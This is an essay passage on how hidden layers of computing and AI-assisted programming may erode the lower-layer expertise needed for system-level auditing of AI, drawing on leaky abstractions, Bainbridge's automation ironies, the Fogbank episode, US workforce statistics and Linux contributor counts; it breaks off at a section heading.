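# Losing expertise in the lower layers of computing, and what it means for auditing AI

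## Layers of a computing system and the argument about lost expertise

Engineers build computing systems in layers, such as the chip, the operating system, the network and the application. Programmers working on one layer use the layer below through an abstraction, which is an interface that lets them use it without knowing how it works. For example, a programmer can save a file by giving it a name and some contents, because other people long ago wrote the code that determines where the bits go on the disk.

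Each new interface of this kind lets most engineers stop thinking about something, which is usually a gain. But engineers now hand much of their programming to AI systems, and some fear that this will erode the knowledge people need to check such systems. They compare it to the move to the cloud, arguing that when companies began renting computers instead of running their own, they stopped producing people who understood the machines.

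### One request, from the application to the chip

Suppose someone types a question into a chat program, which is the application layer. The program keeps track of the conversation and sends the question over the network as an HTTP message, the kind a web browser sends.

The message arrives at the serving software, which *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows* (2026) describes as middleware between applications and the programs that drive the hardware. *Flama* (2026) presents a framework for building such services. In its framework, one component converts the message from any of four formats into a standard form, and another turns the text into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model takes in and puts out. The tokens then go to an inference engine, the program that runs the model on particular hardware. *An MLIR-Based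 Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the model computes a score for each possible next token, a sampling step picks one, and the cycle repeats until an end marker appears. The serving software also groups requests into batches, so one person's question normally runs alongside other people's.

The model starts as a file of weights, the numbers it acquired in training, which no chip can run directly. A compiler translates the model into instructions for a specific chip, mostly before any request comes in. It first writes the model as general operations, then rewrites those as operations the chip supports, and finally produces machine code.

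Much of that code consists of GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one calculation on a graphics processor, the chip that most AI models run on. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) reports that GPU kernels account for most of the running time and that most models share a small set of them for jobs such as multiplying matrices and picking the next token.

The operating system sits beneath these. Its core, the operating-system kernel, allocates the computer's processor, memory and devices, and a driver passes work to the graphics processor. If a large model does not fit on one machine, further software coordinates its parts, which must exchange intermediate results over a network during a calculation.

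The chip is the bottom layer, and the instruction set is the boundary between it and the software above. *EdgeALM* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction set as the list of commands that software can issue and the behaviour that hardware must provide in return. The paper also explains a hardware constraint that affects everything above the chip. To produce one token, the chip must read all the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight only once. With a single user, memory speed therefore limits how fast the chip can produce tokens, and much of its capacity for arithmetic goes unused.

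The number of layers varies by author. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, count six in a language-model service, while Yang and colleagues divide the layers more finely. The boundaries are less clear in real products. Scheinert and colleagues also judge a language-model service to be more complex than an ordinary web service and far less tested in the field.

### Why hiding layers pays

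Nobody could build much while holding all of this in mind. *Leaky Abstractions and the Value of Fast Failure* gives the example of the internet, which abstraction lets people think of as one thing instead of millions of routers, switches and servers. *Flama* offers a smaller example. It works with one inference engine for Linux machines with Nvidia's software and another for Apple's chips, and a developer can write the same application for either. Hiding detail also spreads the benefit of specialist work. Most models share a few GPU kernels, so one person who speeds up a matrix multiplication speeds up many models, and their developers don't need to know about it.

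### The law of leaky abstractions

Each layer hides the details of the layer below it, but never completely. The programmer Joel Spolsky stated this as a law in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his site Joel on Software: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP delivers messages whole and in order, even though it runs on top of IP, a protocol that may lose, damage or reorder them. It does this by checking what arrives and resending the missing pieces. Programmers can therefore treat the network as reliable, except when a cable is cut and nothing arrives, or when an overloaded hub loses so many pieces that everything arrives very slowly.

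A leak occurs when the hidden workings of a layer affect the result above it, so that the interface alone no longer explains what happens. Some leaks only slow a system down. Spolsky mentions equivalent database queries that differ in speed by a factor of thousands. Others change the outcome, as when a mail system lost messages because the file server that held users' forwarding instructions was down. Leaks also occur in AI services. InfoQ (2025) reports that a compiler bug affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

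Spolsky then writes that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning," a distinction on which much of the later worry about expertise rests. A better tool ordinarily lets a programmer finish sooner, but when the abstraction leaks, the programmer has to understand what the tool was hiding, and learning that takes as long as it would have without the tool. For example, a beginner in the language C++ can get by with its convenient text strings until they try to join two pieces of quoted text with a plus sign. The language does not allow this, so the teacher has to explain the older, clumsier representation. Spolsky estimates that a leak can take two weeks to resolve, and advises against hiring a programmer who knows only the top layer. He concludes that, paradoxically, becoming a proficient programmer keeps getting harder as tools improve, because each tool adds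 to what a programmer must know and removes nothing.

A reply posted four days later, *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), objected to the wording. It argued that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and cannot fail. Either the implementation departs from the abstraction and is wrong, or it is faithful and the programmer picked the wrong abstraction. This seems fair as a correction about blame, but the practical problem remains, because anyone who wants to know which has happened must look beneath the interface.

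### One leak in numbers

A program that adds up a table of 20,000 rows and 20,000 columns, 400 million whole numbers in all, can go row by row or column by column. The total is the same either way. (With fractions, the last digits may differ because the computer rounds after each addition, which is a small example of a lower layer affecting the result.) The two versions of the code differ only in the order of two lines.

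Memory does not supply numbers one at a time, however. The processor has a small, fast store, the cache, and fills it from main memory in fixed blocks. Li, in *Cache-Friendly Code*, gives typical sizes: 64 bytes for a block and 8 bytes for a number, hence eight numbers to a block. The programming language C lays a table out in memory row after row. Going along a row, the program fetches one block and finds the next seven numbers already there:

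400,000,000 ÷ 8 = 50,000,000 fetches

When the program reads down a column, each number is 20,000 places after the previous one in memory, so it is in a different block. The program fetches a 64-byte block for each number and uses only 8 bytes of it. This takes about 400 million fetches and moves 25.6 billion bytes from memory, compared with 3.2 billion when the program reads row by row.

The number of fetches needed to read the table by column depends on the table's size. With a small table, the seven neighbours in each block are still in the cache when the program starts on the next column, so there is no penalty. But here one column touches 20,000 blocks, or 1.28 million bytes, and a cache smaller than that overwrites the early blocks before the program needs them again. This is why *Lecture 13 Cache Performance* says that nearly every step down a column requires a fetch "if the data is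 large enough".

Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) report that processing a table with the same number of rows and columns took 1.71 seconds by row and 16.98 seconds by column. Going by column took about ten times as long, compared with the eight times expected from the number of fetches. The two ratios need not match exactly, because the size of each number and other features of the processor also affect the time.

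The rule "go by rows" is backwards in Fortran, an older language still used for scientific computing. According to Mississippi State University's *Hardware and Data Layout*, Fortran stores tables by column. A programmer who knows about blocks will choose the right order in both languages without memorising a rule.

### Auditing, oversight and lower-layer expertise

That last ability is a small example of lower-layer expertise, which is the ability to explain, predict and repair what happens beneath the interface that most engineers work with. With the table, the expert can explain the seventeen seconds, predict that the problem will reverse in Fortran and vanish for a small table, and repair it by swapping two lines. What counts as a lower layer changes over time. Managing memory by hand was once an ordinary part of programming. If most engineers eventually work by instructing an AI in English,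 reading program code will become lower-layer expertise too.

Auditing AI means examining an AI system, its code, its tests or the machinery that runs it, to find out whether it does what its makers say. Usage varies a good deal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe auditing as outside experts verifying a company's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examining only the technology, and "assurance" for examining both the technology and the process of making it.

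*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) draws the most useful distinction for the question of expertise, between governance-level and system-level audits. A governance-level audit examines who may decide what, mainly through interviews and documents. A system-level audit checks whether safeguards such as access controls and monitoring work in practice. The paper warns that governance audits alone cannot establish that the technical safeguards are effective. An auditor can do a good deal of governance work without knowing what a GPU kernel is, so any claim that auditing needs lower-layer expertise has to be mainly about system-level audits.

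Brundage and colleagues also warn against what they call an abstraction error, which is judging a whole company or system from one part or from a simplified picture of it. For instance, an auditor might test a model thoroughly, but if the company then relaxes a filter or changes which model handles which requests, the results no longer describe what the public is using. "Abstraction" here covers more than software interfaces, but the mistake is closely related to Spolsky's leak because in both cases the omitted detail matters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware as well as models and governance.

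Auditing is part of oversight, the wider work of watching, checking and correcting AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human monitoring of a system, with people intervening when they judge that risk requires it. They add that intervening takes both the control to act and the understanding to see that action is needed.

### The argument in five premises

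Several authors have argued that AI undermines this understanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the argument most strongly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI systems wears down the mental capacities that reliable checking requires. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and described a "paradox of supervision" in which using its AI model Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade from relying on Claude too much.

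Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model this worry mathematically. An organisation relies on an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. A better checker reduces the benefit of additional human skill while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. In their numerical illustration, which uses assumed rather than observed values, the better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. When that checker first fails, the organisation catches 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for an organisation that had the weaker checker. The model shows that this outcome does not require foolish decisions, since its decision makers foresee the loss of skill and accept it.

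None of these works is specifically about the lower layers of computing, but combined with the history of abstraction, they lead to the following argument.

1. When a platform shift hides a layer, fewer people come to understand that layer.
2. AI-assisted engineering is such a shift.
3. AI-assisted engineering weakens the skills of individual engineers and the supply of new experts.
4. Auditing AI depends on those skills.
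5. Nothing will replace them in time.

Therefore AI-assisted engineering will erode the expertise on which oversight of AI depends.

In premise 1, a platform shift is a change in the interface on which most engineers work. "Fewer people" could mean thinning, a fall in the number of experts, either in total or relative to the systems that depend on them. It could also mean concentration, where the experts gather in a few employers and the total need not fall. In *It's A Trap! How Our Abstractions Are Failing Us*, a talk to engineers who keep large services running, Henry listed "silos of knowledge" among the things going wrong, which sounds more like concentration. An outside auditor might find concentration just as awkward as thinning if the silos belong to the companies under audit.

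Premise 2 rests on a comparison made by some engineers at Anthropic. They see programming in English as the next step after assembly language, which is close to the chip's own instructions, and the higher-level languages that followed. One of them remarked that with the move to higher-level languages, most engineers lost a deep understanding of how programs handle memory, which the table example requires.

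Premise 3 covers two different problems. Atrophy is the loss of a skill through disuse, while a failure of skill formation means that a newcomer never acquires the skill. A senior engineer in Anthropic's interviews could tell what a right answer should look like because they had learned to program "the hard way", and expected that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to develop the same ability. A profession could suffer badly from a lack of skilled newcomers while its veterans kept their skills, and nobody would notice much for some years.

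In its account of an experiment on learning to code with AI, Anthropic writes that people will still need the skills to catch errors and to oversee AI where the stakes are high. This bears on premise 4, but the premise needs more specific evidence, namely faults in AI systems that an auditor would miss without knowing the layer where they arise.

Premise 5 depends largely on the words "in time". AI tools, formal proof or deliberate training might each make up for the missing experts, and one Anthropic engineer was confident that faded skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Gan and Gan quantify the effect of waiting. Suppose an organisation loses a tenth of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to count. It suffers three losses before the training helps, so to keep at least one unit of skill throughout, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 units. Training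 that begins only when the need appears comes too late for decisions made before it takes effect.

The argument depends more on premises 4 and 5 than on premises 1 and 2. Premises 1 and 2 are based on history, and if AI turned out to be quite unlike earlier platform shifts, direct evidence that it weakens skills could still support the argument through premise 3. But the argument fails if either premise 4 or premise 5 is false. If auditors can do their work without lower-layer expertise, or can get it from somewhere else soon enough, engineers may lose a great deal of knowledge without making oversight of AI worse.

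## How hiding a layer reduces the number of people who understand it

Premise 1 holds because people mostly learn how a layer works by having to deal with it, and a good interface means they seldom have to. This can cause several kinds of loss, which writers on the subject tend not to distinguish.

### Five things that "losing a skill" can mean

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, treats at least three different effects of technology on skilled work as one problem. Its examples include archers, whose trade ended because of gunpowder, and doctors who found fewer precancerous growths in the bowel after losing an AI aid they were used to. It also includes people with little training who can now do skilled work with AI, which drives wages down.

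The archers' skill became obsolete, meaning that nothing important depends on it any more. Losing an obsolete skill does not harm oversight, but not every vanished computing skill is obsolete. As long as a hidden layer can leak, somebody has to be able to repair it, even if the need comes up only once in ten years.

When expertise thins, by contrast, it is still needed. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints a study, written with Graham Spinardi, of American nuclear weapons designers. One interviewee said the country had about eighty designers at the peak, around 1976, and about fifty good ones by the late 1980s. Expertise can also thin when the number of experts grows more slowly than the work. Gan and Gan cite the machine-learning conference ICLR, where the number of area chairs, the researchers who weigh the reviewers' reports and help decide which papers to accept, grew by 31.9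 percent between 2024 and 2025. Submissions grew by 59.8 percent, so the number of papers per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

Expertise is concentrated when the experts work for only a few employers. Another of the weapons interviewees counted about forty designers at the Livermore laboratory and thirty at Los Alamos, apparently rough counts, and said they were the only people who understand nuclear explosions. Anyone wanting a second opinion would have had only two employers to ask, however many designers worked there.

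Atrophy happens to an individual. The bowel doctors may be an example, but Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational, so a change in effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

Deskilling, strictly speaking, happens to a job. When a machine takes over the difficult part of the work, the job immediately needs less skill, but the worker is still as skilled as before. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes workers at automated plants who insisted on high pay after such a change, as the last sign of a status that the job no longer justified. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

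### How automation removes the practice it depends on

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* about industrial process plants. Later writers on lost skill often cite the paper, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it directly to AI agents. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) explain an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes a problem bigger.

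The argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over was always the hard part, and operators used to stay in practice for it by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

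Bainbridge then explains that taking over requires, among other things, manual skill. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas beginners make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the automatic system may handle the plant like a beginner. The veteran will also be taking over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual.

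Operators also need to know how the process behaves, or they cannot work out what to do when the procedures do not cover a situation. Bainbridge gives two reasons why automation undermines this knowledge. Experienced operators have trouble recalling it because people easily recall only what they use often. New operators have trouble acquiring it because people learn it only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and they do not retain classroom teaching without practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) finds both problems in recent research on medical training and software, where failing to acquire a skill is now called "never-skilling" to distinguish it from deskilling. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have."

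An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier than taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator must also judge whether the system is doing the job properly, although its owners installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

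Only part of this applies to computing. An engineer looking for a bug often has hours or days, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. A feel for the system's current state matters mainly to whoever is on call when a service goes down. The point about long-term knowledge applies best, and later research makes it more worrying. Gan and Gan cite work on skill retention in which cognitive skills faded faster with disuse than physical ones.

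Bainbridge's operator remains responsible for the plant, but when an abstraction hides a layer, most engineers stop being responsible for that layer because another team or company maintains it. They can sensibly forget how it works or never learn it, and their employers have little reason to pay for the knowledge. Whether the expertise survives then depends on how many newcomers still have a reason to learn it.

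### Why the loss shows late

Suppose that 10,000 people understand some layer, that 4 percent of them leave each year, and that 400 newcomers reach mastery each year. (All these figures are invented to show the arithmetic.) Since 4 percent of 10,000 is 400, the number stays level. Then a new platform hides the layer and only 200 newcomers a year reach mastery. If N is the number of experts, it now changes at a rate of 200 − 0.04N a year, and it stops falling when departures also equal 200, which happens at 200 ÷ 0.04 = 5,000 experts. After t years the number is

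N(t) = 5,000 + 5,000e^(−0.04t)

The first 5,000 is the number of experts the profession is heading towards. The second term is the surplus above that level, which shrinks by about 4 percent a year. After ten years, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67 and N is about 8,350, so the profession still has about five-sixths as many experts as it started with, even though the supply of new ones has been halved for the whole decade.

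Even this makes the loss look more sudden than it would normally be, because a platform shift first affects beginners. If mastery takes eight years, people who started before the shift go on qualifying for eight years afterwards, and the count doesn't move at all. After ten years the profession has felt only two years of reduced supply:

5,000 + 5,000e^(−0.08) ≈ 9,600

Anyone who counted the experts at that point would find a fall of 4 percent and probably think little of it.

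Even if employers do take it seriously and immediately hire as many beginners as they used to, those beginners also need eight years to become experts. The number of experts therefore keeps falling until year 18, when it reaches 8,350, and making up half of the shortfall takes roughly another 17 years.

| Years after the shift | New experts halve at once | Beginners halve, mastery takes eight years | Beginners halve, intake restored in year 10 |
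|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 8,350 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| 20 | 7,250 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
| 30 | 6,500 | 7,050 | 9,000 |

Experts who lose their skill through disuse add to the decline. If this happens to a further 2 percent each year, the outflow becomes 6 percent. With the supply of new experts halved at once, about 7,000 experts are left after ten years instead of 8,350. The other 1,350 or so may still have the right job titles, so a headcount will not reveal the loss.

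The model assumes that people leave at the same rate whatever their age, so a profession with many people near retirement could shrink much faster than it predicts. It also leaves out the possibility that a shortage raises pay and attracts newcomers. Most importantly, it leaves out possible growth in the total number of engineers. If the share of new engineers who master the layer halves while the number of new engineers doubles, 400 a year still master it. The model shows how a loss would unfold, but only workforce data, such as the figures on the move to the cloud, can show whether one has happened.

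### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The slow recovery would matter less if people could learn a forgotten layer quickly from documents. How much they can learn this way depends on how much of the expertise is explicit, meaning someone can put it into words or symbols and pass on a copy. The rest is tacit knowledge, which the people who hold it have not put into words and perhaps cannot. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and children learn to ride by practising rather than by following a list of instructions.

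To study tacit knowledge, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers used simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, based on well-established physics, but said that the programs still left out major pieces of physics and that knowing which results to trust took judgement. One designer had tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook, but found it "too dynamic" to record. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years of working alongside older designers to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

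Attempts to copy the atomic bomb support the same conclusion. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American design. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain had people who had worked on the original, but its programme took five years and produced a different design from the one it had meant to copy.

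This evidence has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose occupation is under threat may exaggerate how hard they are to replace. The Soviet Union also had to create a whole atomic industry, and Britain had fewer resources for making the nuclear material, so missing tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay. The first test in each later nuclear country seems to have succeeded, so the lack of tacit knowledge slowed these countries but did not stop them.

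Tacit knowledge disappears with the people who have it unless they pass it on. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapon designers and said the number was shrinking fast. A few years later, the country had to relearn how to make one ingredient of its warheads.

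The ingredient was Fogbank, a secret material whose production ended in the 1990s. The government dismantled the facilities, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed Fogbank again. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

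The agency considered an easier-to-make substitute but rejected it because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late, leaving only about a year. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead appeared in September 2008, a year behind schedule. In its own review of an earlier warhead, the agency had warned that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

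Relearning the process accounts for only part of the $69 million usually cited as the cost of this episode. GAO attributes $22 million to the production problems, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

In answers that appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had never forgotten how to make the material and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, though it conceded that retirements had complicated the work. The Center read the audit as evidence of bad planning at least as much as of missing staff. This seems fair, because a plant that opened on time would have left another year for learning. But the agency had recognised from the start that it lacked the expertise, and it still underestimated how long regaining it would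 take.

Software is easier to preserve than Fogbank, because anyone can copy a program exactly and the copy will run even if nobody understands it. But people forget why the code has each of its oddities, and they lose the sense of where to look when the program fails. This knowledge is closer to the designers' judgement about their simulations than to knowing how to make Fogbank, and a new team would have to rebuild it largely by working on real faults.

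### Whether a few experts are enough

Perhaps none of this matters as long as some experts remain. The plants Bainbridge described each needed an operator on site, but a repair to a shared layer of software, such as a GPU kernel, helps everyone who uses that layer. The number of experts therefore need not grow with the number of systems, and a fall from 10,000 to 5,000 experts might eliminate only some duplicated work.

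This is a good argument about repair, but somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can repair it. A leak may appear only with one customer's data on one kind of machine. For example, adding up a table by columns is slow only if the table is large. Somebody also has to check the supplier's claims about its own product.

A survey that only counted the experts on a hidden layer would not show where they work. Two industries could rely on the same layer and have 100 experts each, but in the first, all 100 might work for three suppliers, while in the second, a handful might work for the suppliers and the rest be spread among customers and inspectors.

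The first industry probably copes better with obvious failures. Its experts see faults from every customer, check one another's work and train their successors on the job, which matters a great deal if much of the knowledge is tacit. The American weapons designers relied on this kind of apprenticeship and review. In the second industry, a company's only expert has nobody to learn from, and ten customers may each spend a week on the same problem.

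A supplier's tests may be too weak to reveal a fault, or the fault may be expensive to admit. In the second industry, a customer or an inspector can investigate it, whereas in the first, the inspector has to ask the supplier's staff and cannot judge the answer. If every expert misses one fault in five, a supplier's expert and an equally skilled inspector who check independently will both miss only one in twenty-five. If the inspector can only read the supplier's results, one fault in five will still be missed.

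GAO described a real case of this in its report on Fogbank. The NNSA was also refurbishing the B61 bomb, and the Air Force was supposed to review the design and the tests. According to Air Force officials, the officer in charge of the review lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do it. The NNSA skipped some of the agreed tests, and the Air Force did not object until most of the testing was over and full production was about to start. The NNSA then agreed to further tests, but scheduled them to finish after all the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile. The United States still had people who understood the bomb well enough to see what was missing, but they worked for the organisation under review. So in the move to the cloud, who employed the specialists afterwards matters as well as how many there were.

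## What the move to the cloud did to operating-system, networking and hardware skills

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and ready-made services over a network. The largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. If premise 1 is right, about twenty years of cloud computing should have affected how many people understand servers, networks and operating systems. The available figures are incomplete and do not all agree.

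### What customers handed over

How much a company hands over depends on what it rents. The most basic product is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. The provider runs several on one physical machine, and the customer chooses and updates the operating system on each one it rents. With a managed service, such as a database that the provider runs, the customer only sends data and queries.

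| Task | Own servers | Rented virtual machine | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling, replacing broken parts | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Cables, switches and routers | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Sharing out a physical machine | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Updating and tuning the operating system | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Deciding who may connect | Customer | Customer | Customer |

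A customer that hands a task to a cloud provider usually can no longer see how it is done. If a database on a company's own server starts taking twice as long to answer, an administrator can look for disk errors, check whether a switch is losing data, and see which other programs are using the processor. On a rented virtual machine, the administrator can still examine the operating system, but not the physical disk or the switches. Linux reports "steal time", which is how long the virtual machine had work ready but had to wait while the provider's software ran something else. A high figure suggests that other customers are competing for the processor, though the administrator cannot see who they are. With a managed database, the administrator usually cannot log in to the operating system at all, and sees only the measurements the provider chooses to publish.

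If Premise 1 is true, customers should have lost the most knowledge about physical machines and networks, because the provider takes these over whatever the customer rents. They should have lost less knowledge about operating systems, since anyone who rents a virtual machine still has to maintain its operating system.

### Administrators and network architects

American workforce statistics give the longest record, although they measure jobs rather than knowledge. Network and computer systems administrators install and maintain an organisation's servers and networks, and the cloud took over much of that work. They held 339,900 jobs in 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook page *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*. By 2024 this had fallen to 331,500, and the bureau projected a further fall of 4 percent by 2034.

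The outlook is better for network architects. They held 181,800 jobs in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Network Architects* projects growth of 8 percent by 2035. The bureau expects this growth partly because companies that move to the cloud need somebody to design their new networks, and partly because companies are upgrading their systems for AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has changed its forecast for administrators' jobs from growth to decline. *Projected percent change in employment, by selected IT and computer-related occupations, 2019–29* put growth at 4.3 percent, and above 14 percent in two alternative scenarios that allowed for lasting effects of the pandemic. The bureau's table for 2022–32, *emp by detailed occupation*, still showed slight growth, but the next year's forecast showed a decline. For architects, the bureau's forecasts rose from modest growth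 to strong growth, including 12 percent for 2024–34.

| Forecast period | Administrators | Network architects |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–29 | +4.3% | +5.0% |
| 2022–32 | +2.5% | +3.5% |
| 2023–33 | −2.6% | +13.4% |
| 2024–34 | −4% | +12% |
| 2025–35 | −4.1% | +8% |

Careers websites disagree about the last figure for administrators. Arizona State University's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* shows a rise of 0.7 percent and cites no source for it. A page with the same title on the careers site Assessment.com shows a fall from 323,600 jobs to 310,400 and cites the bureau's projections. The fall is very probably the official figure, because Assessment.com's median pay for the occupation, $99,130, also matches the bureau's exactly, while the university's page gives $98,819.

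These percentages are projections of what would happen under certain assumptions, not counts of jobs already lost. One assumption, according to *Employment Projections* (2026), is that technology advances about as fast as it has in the past. The bureau advises readers to pay more attention to the direction of a change than to its exact size. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* adds that the bureau adjusts for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence.

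The job counts are better evidence than the forecasts. The number of administrators fell from 339,900 in 2022 to 331,500 in 2024 and 323,600 in 2025, a loss of 4.8 percent in three years. The forecast made from the 2024 count implied losing about 13,000 jobs over a decade, and about 7,900 were lost in the first year. These are survey estimates, so a change of a percent or two may be noise. The number of architects rose only from 180,200 in 2022 to 181,800 in 2025, so the strong growth forecast for them has yet to happen.

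Employment fell most steeply among computer network support specialists, who test networks and fix everyday faults. They held 177,900 jobs in 2022. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, lists 152,700 for 2024, a fall of 14 percent. The bureau had expected the occupation to grow.

For each occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes the reasons behind its forecast, and these differ in a way that matters for premise 1. It expects network support to shrink as a share of employment because companies "complete cloud migrations and outsource network support to cloud providers." This is concentration. Administrators have a different problem. The bureau expects DevOps engineers and software developers to take over their duties, and software to automate more of the rest. (DevOps engineers run servers largely by writing code that sets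 them up.)

So some of the missing administrators may still work for the same employers under new job titles. The statistics don't measure whether they know as much about the machines as they used to. A DevOps engineer may understand an operating system very well, or may know only which settings the cloud provider's interface offers.

Even when the bureau expected the number of administrators to grow, its forecast implied that their share of computing jobs would fall from 6.9 percent in 2022 to 6.2 percent by 2032. Whether this means a loss of expertise depends on how much work each administrator can now do. An administrator who used to look after twenty servers by hand can look after thousands with scripts, and may well understand them no worse.

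An architect typically needs at least five years in a related job, and the bureau's main example of such a job is administrator. The bureau expects about 9,600 openings a year for architects and 13,400 for administrators, down from 19,800 for administrators in its 2022–32 forecast. More than 300,000 administrators are still at work, so employers will not run out of candidates soon. But a company that hires architects and no longer hires administrators relies on other companies to train its future architects, and the number of jobs that provide that training is falling.

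Not all network architects work for cloud providers. About a quarter work in computer systems design and related services, 11 percent in finance and insurance, and 9 percent in telecommunications. A bank's network architect may know little about what happens inside a provider's network, but is well placed to question what the provider says about it.

### The people who maintain Linux

Operating-system expertise is easier to study because the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs on most cloud servers, work in public, and the kernel's records show who wrote each change. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project, counted 389 developers for a release in 2005, 1,150 for one in 2009 and 1,825 for one in 2017. Jonathan Corbet publishes similar counts on LWN, a Linux news site, including *Some 6.9 development statistics* (2024), *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel*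 (2025) and *Some 6.16 development statistics* (2025). In *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026), he reported 2,141 developers for the February 2026 release, a record at the time.

| Release | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9, May 2024 | 2,028 | 285 |
| 6.15, May 2025 | 2,068 | not given |
| 6.16, July 2025 | 2,057 | 310 |
| 6.19, February 2026 | 2,141 | 333 |

The number of developers has risen more than fivefold over almost exactly the period in which the cloud was supposed to be making such knowledge rare. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of premise 1. But growth has slowed. The number nearly tripled between 2005 and 2009, but rose only 17 percent between 2017 and 2026.

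The code has also grown, so developers may be getting scarcer relative to the work. The Linux kernel had about 6.6 million lines in 2005, or 17,000 for each developer who contributed to the release. By 2017 it had about 24 million, or 13,000 per developer. A reader's comment on Corbet's article puts release 6.19 at 36.6 million lines, or about 17,000 per developer again. The comparison is rough, because people count lines in different ways and much of the growth is long lists of hardware settings that nobody needs to study closely. The ratio shows no sign of a collapse, but since 2017 it has moved in the direction that premise 1 predicts.

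Changing one line does not make a developer an expert. To see how many newcomers stay, Corbet followed the 5,424 people who first contributed to one of the 5.x releases, which came out between early 2019 and mid-2022. Of these, 1,943 (36 percent) never contributed to another release, and a further 16 percent contributed to only one more. Just under 20 percent, 1,067 people, were still contributing in 2025. On average, each of the twenty 5.x releases brought in about 270 newcomers, of whom roughly 53 were still contributing three to six years later. Corbet leaves open whether this is good or bad. Such retention would be unremarkable for a hobby, but in a profession that takes years to master, the number of people who stay matters much more than the number who join.

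Knowledge of old code is useful in this work. Corbet found that sixteen of the fixes in release 6.16 were for bugs that were already in the code when the project's current records began in 2005. Fixing them required understanding code that was at least twenty years old.

#### Who decides what goes in

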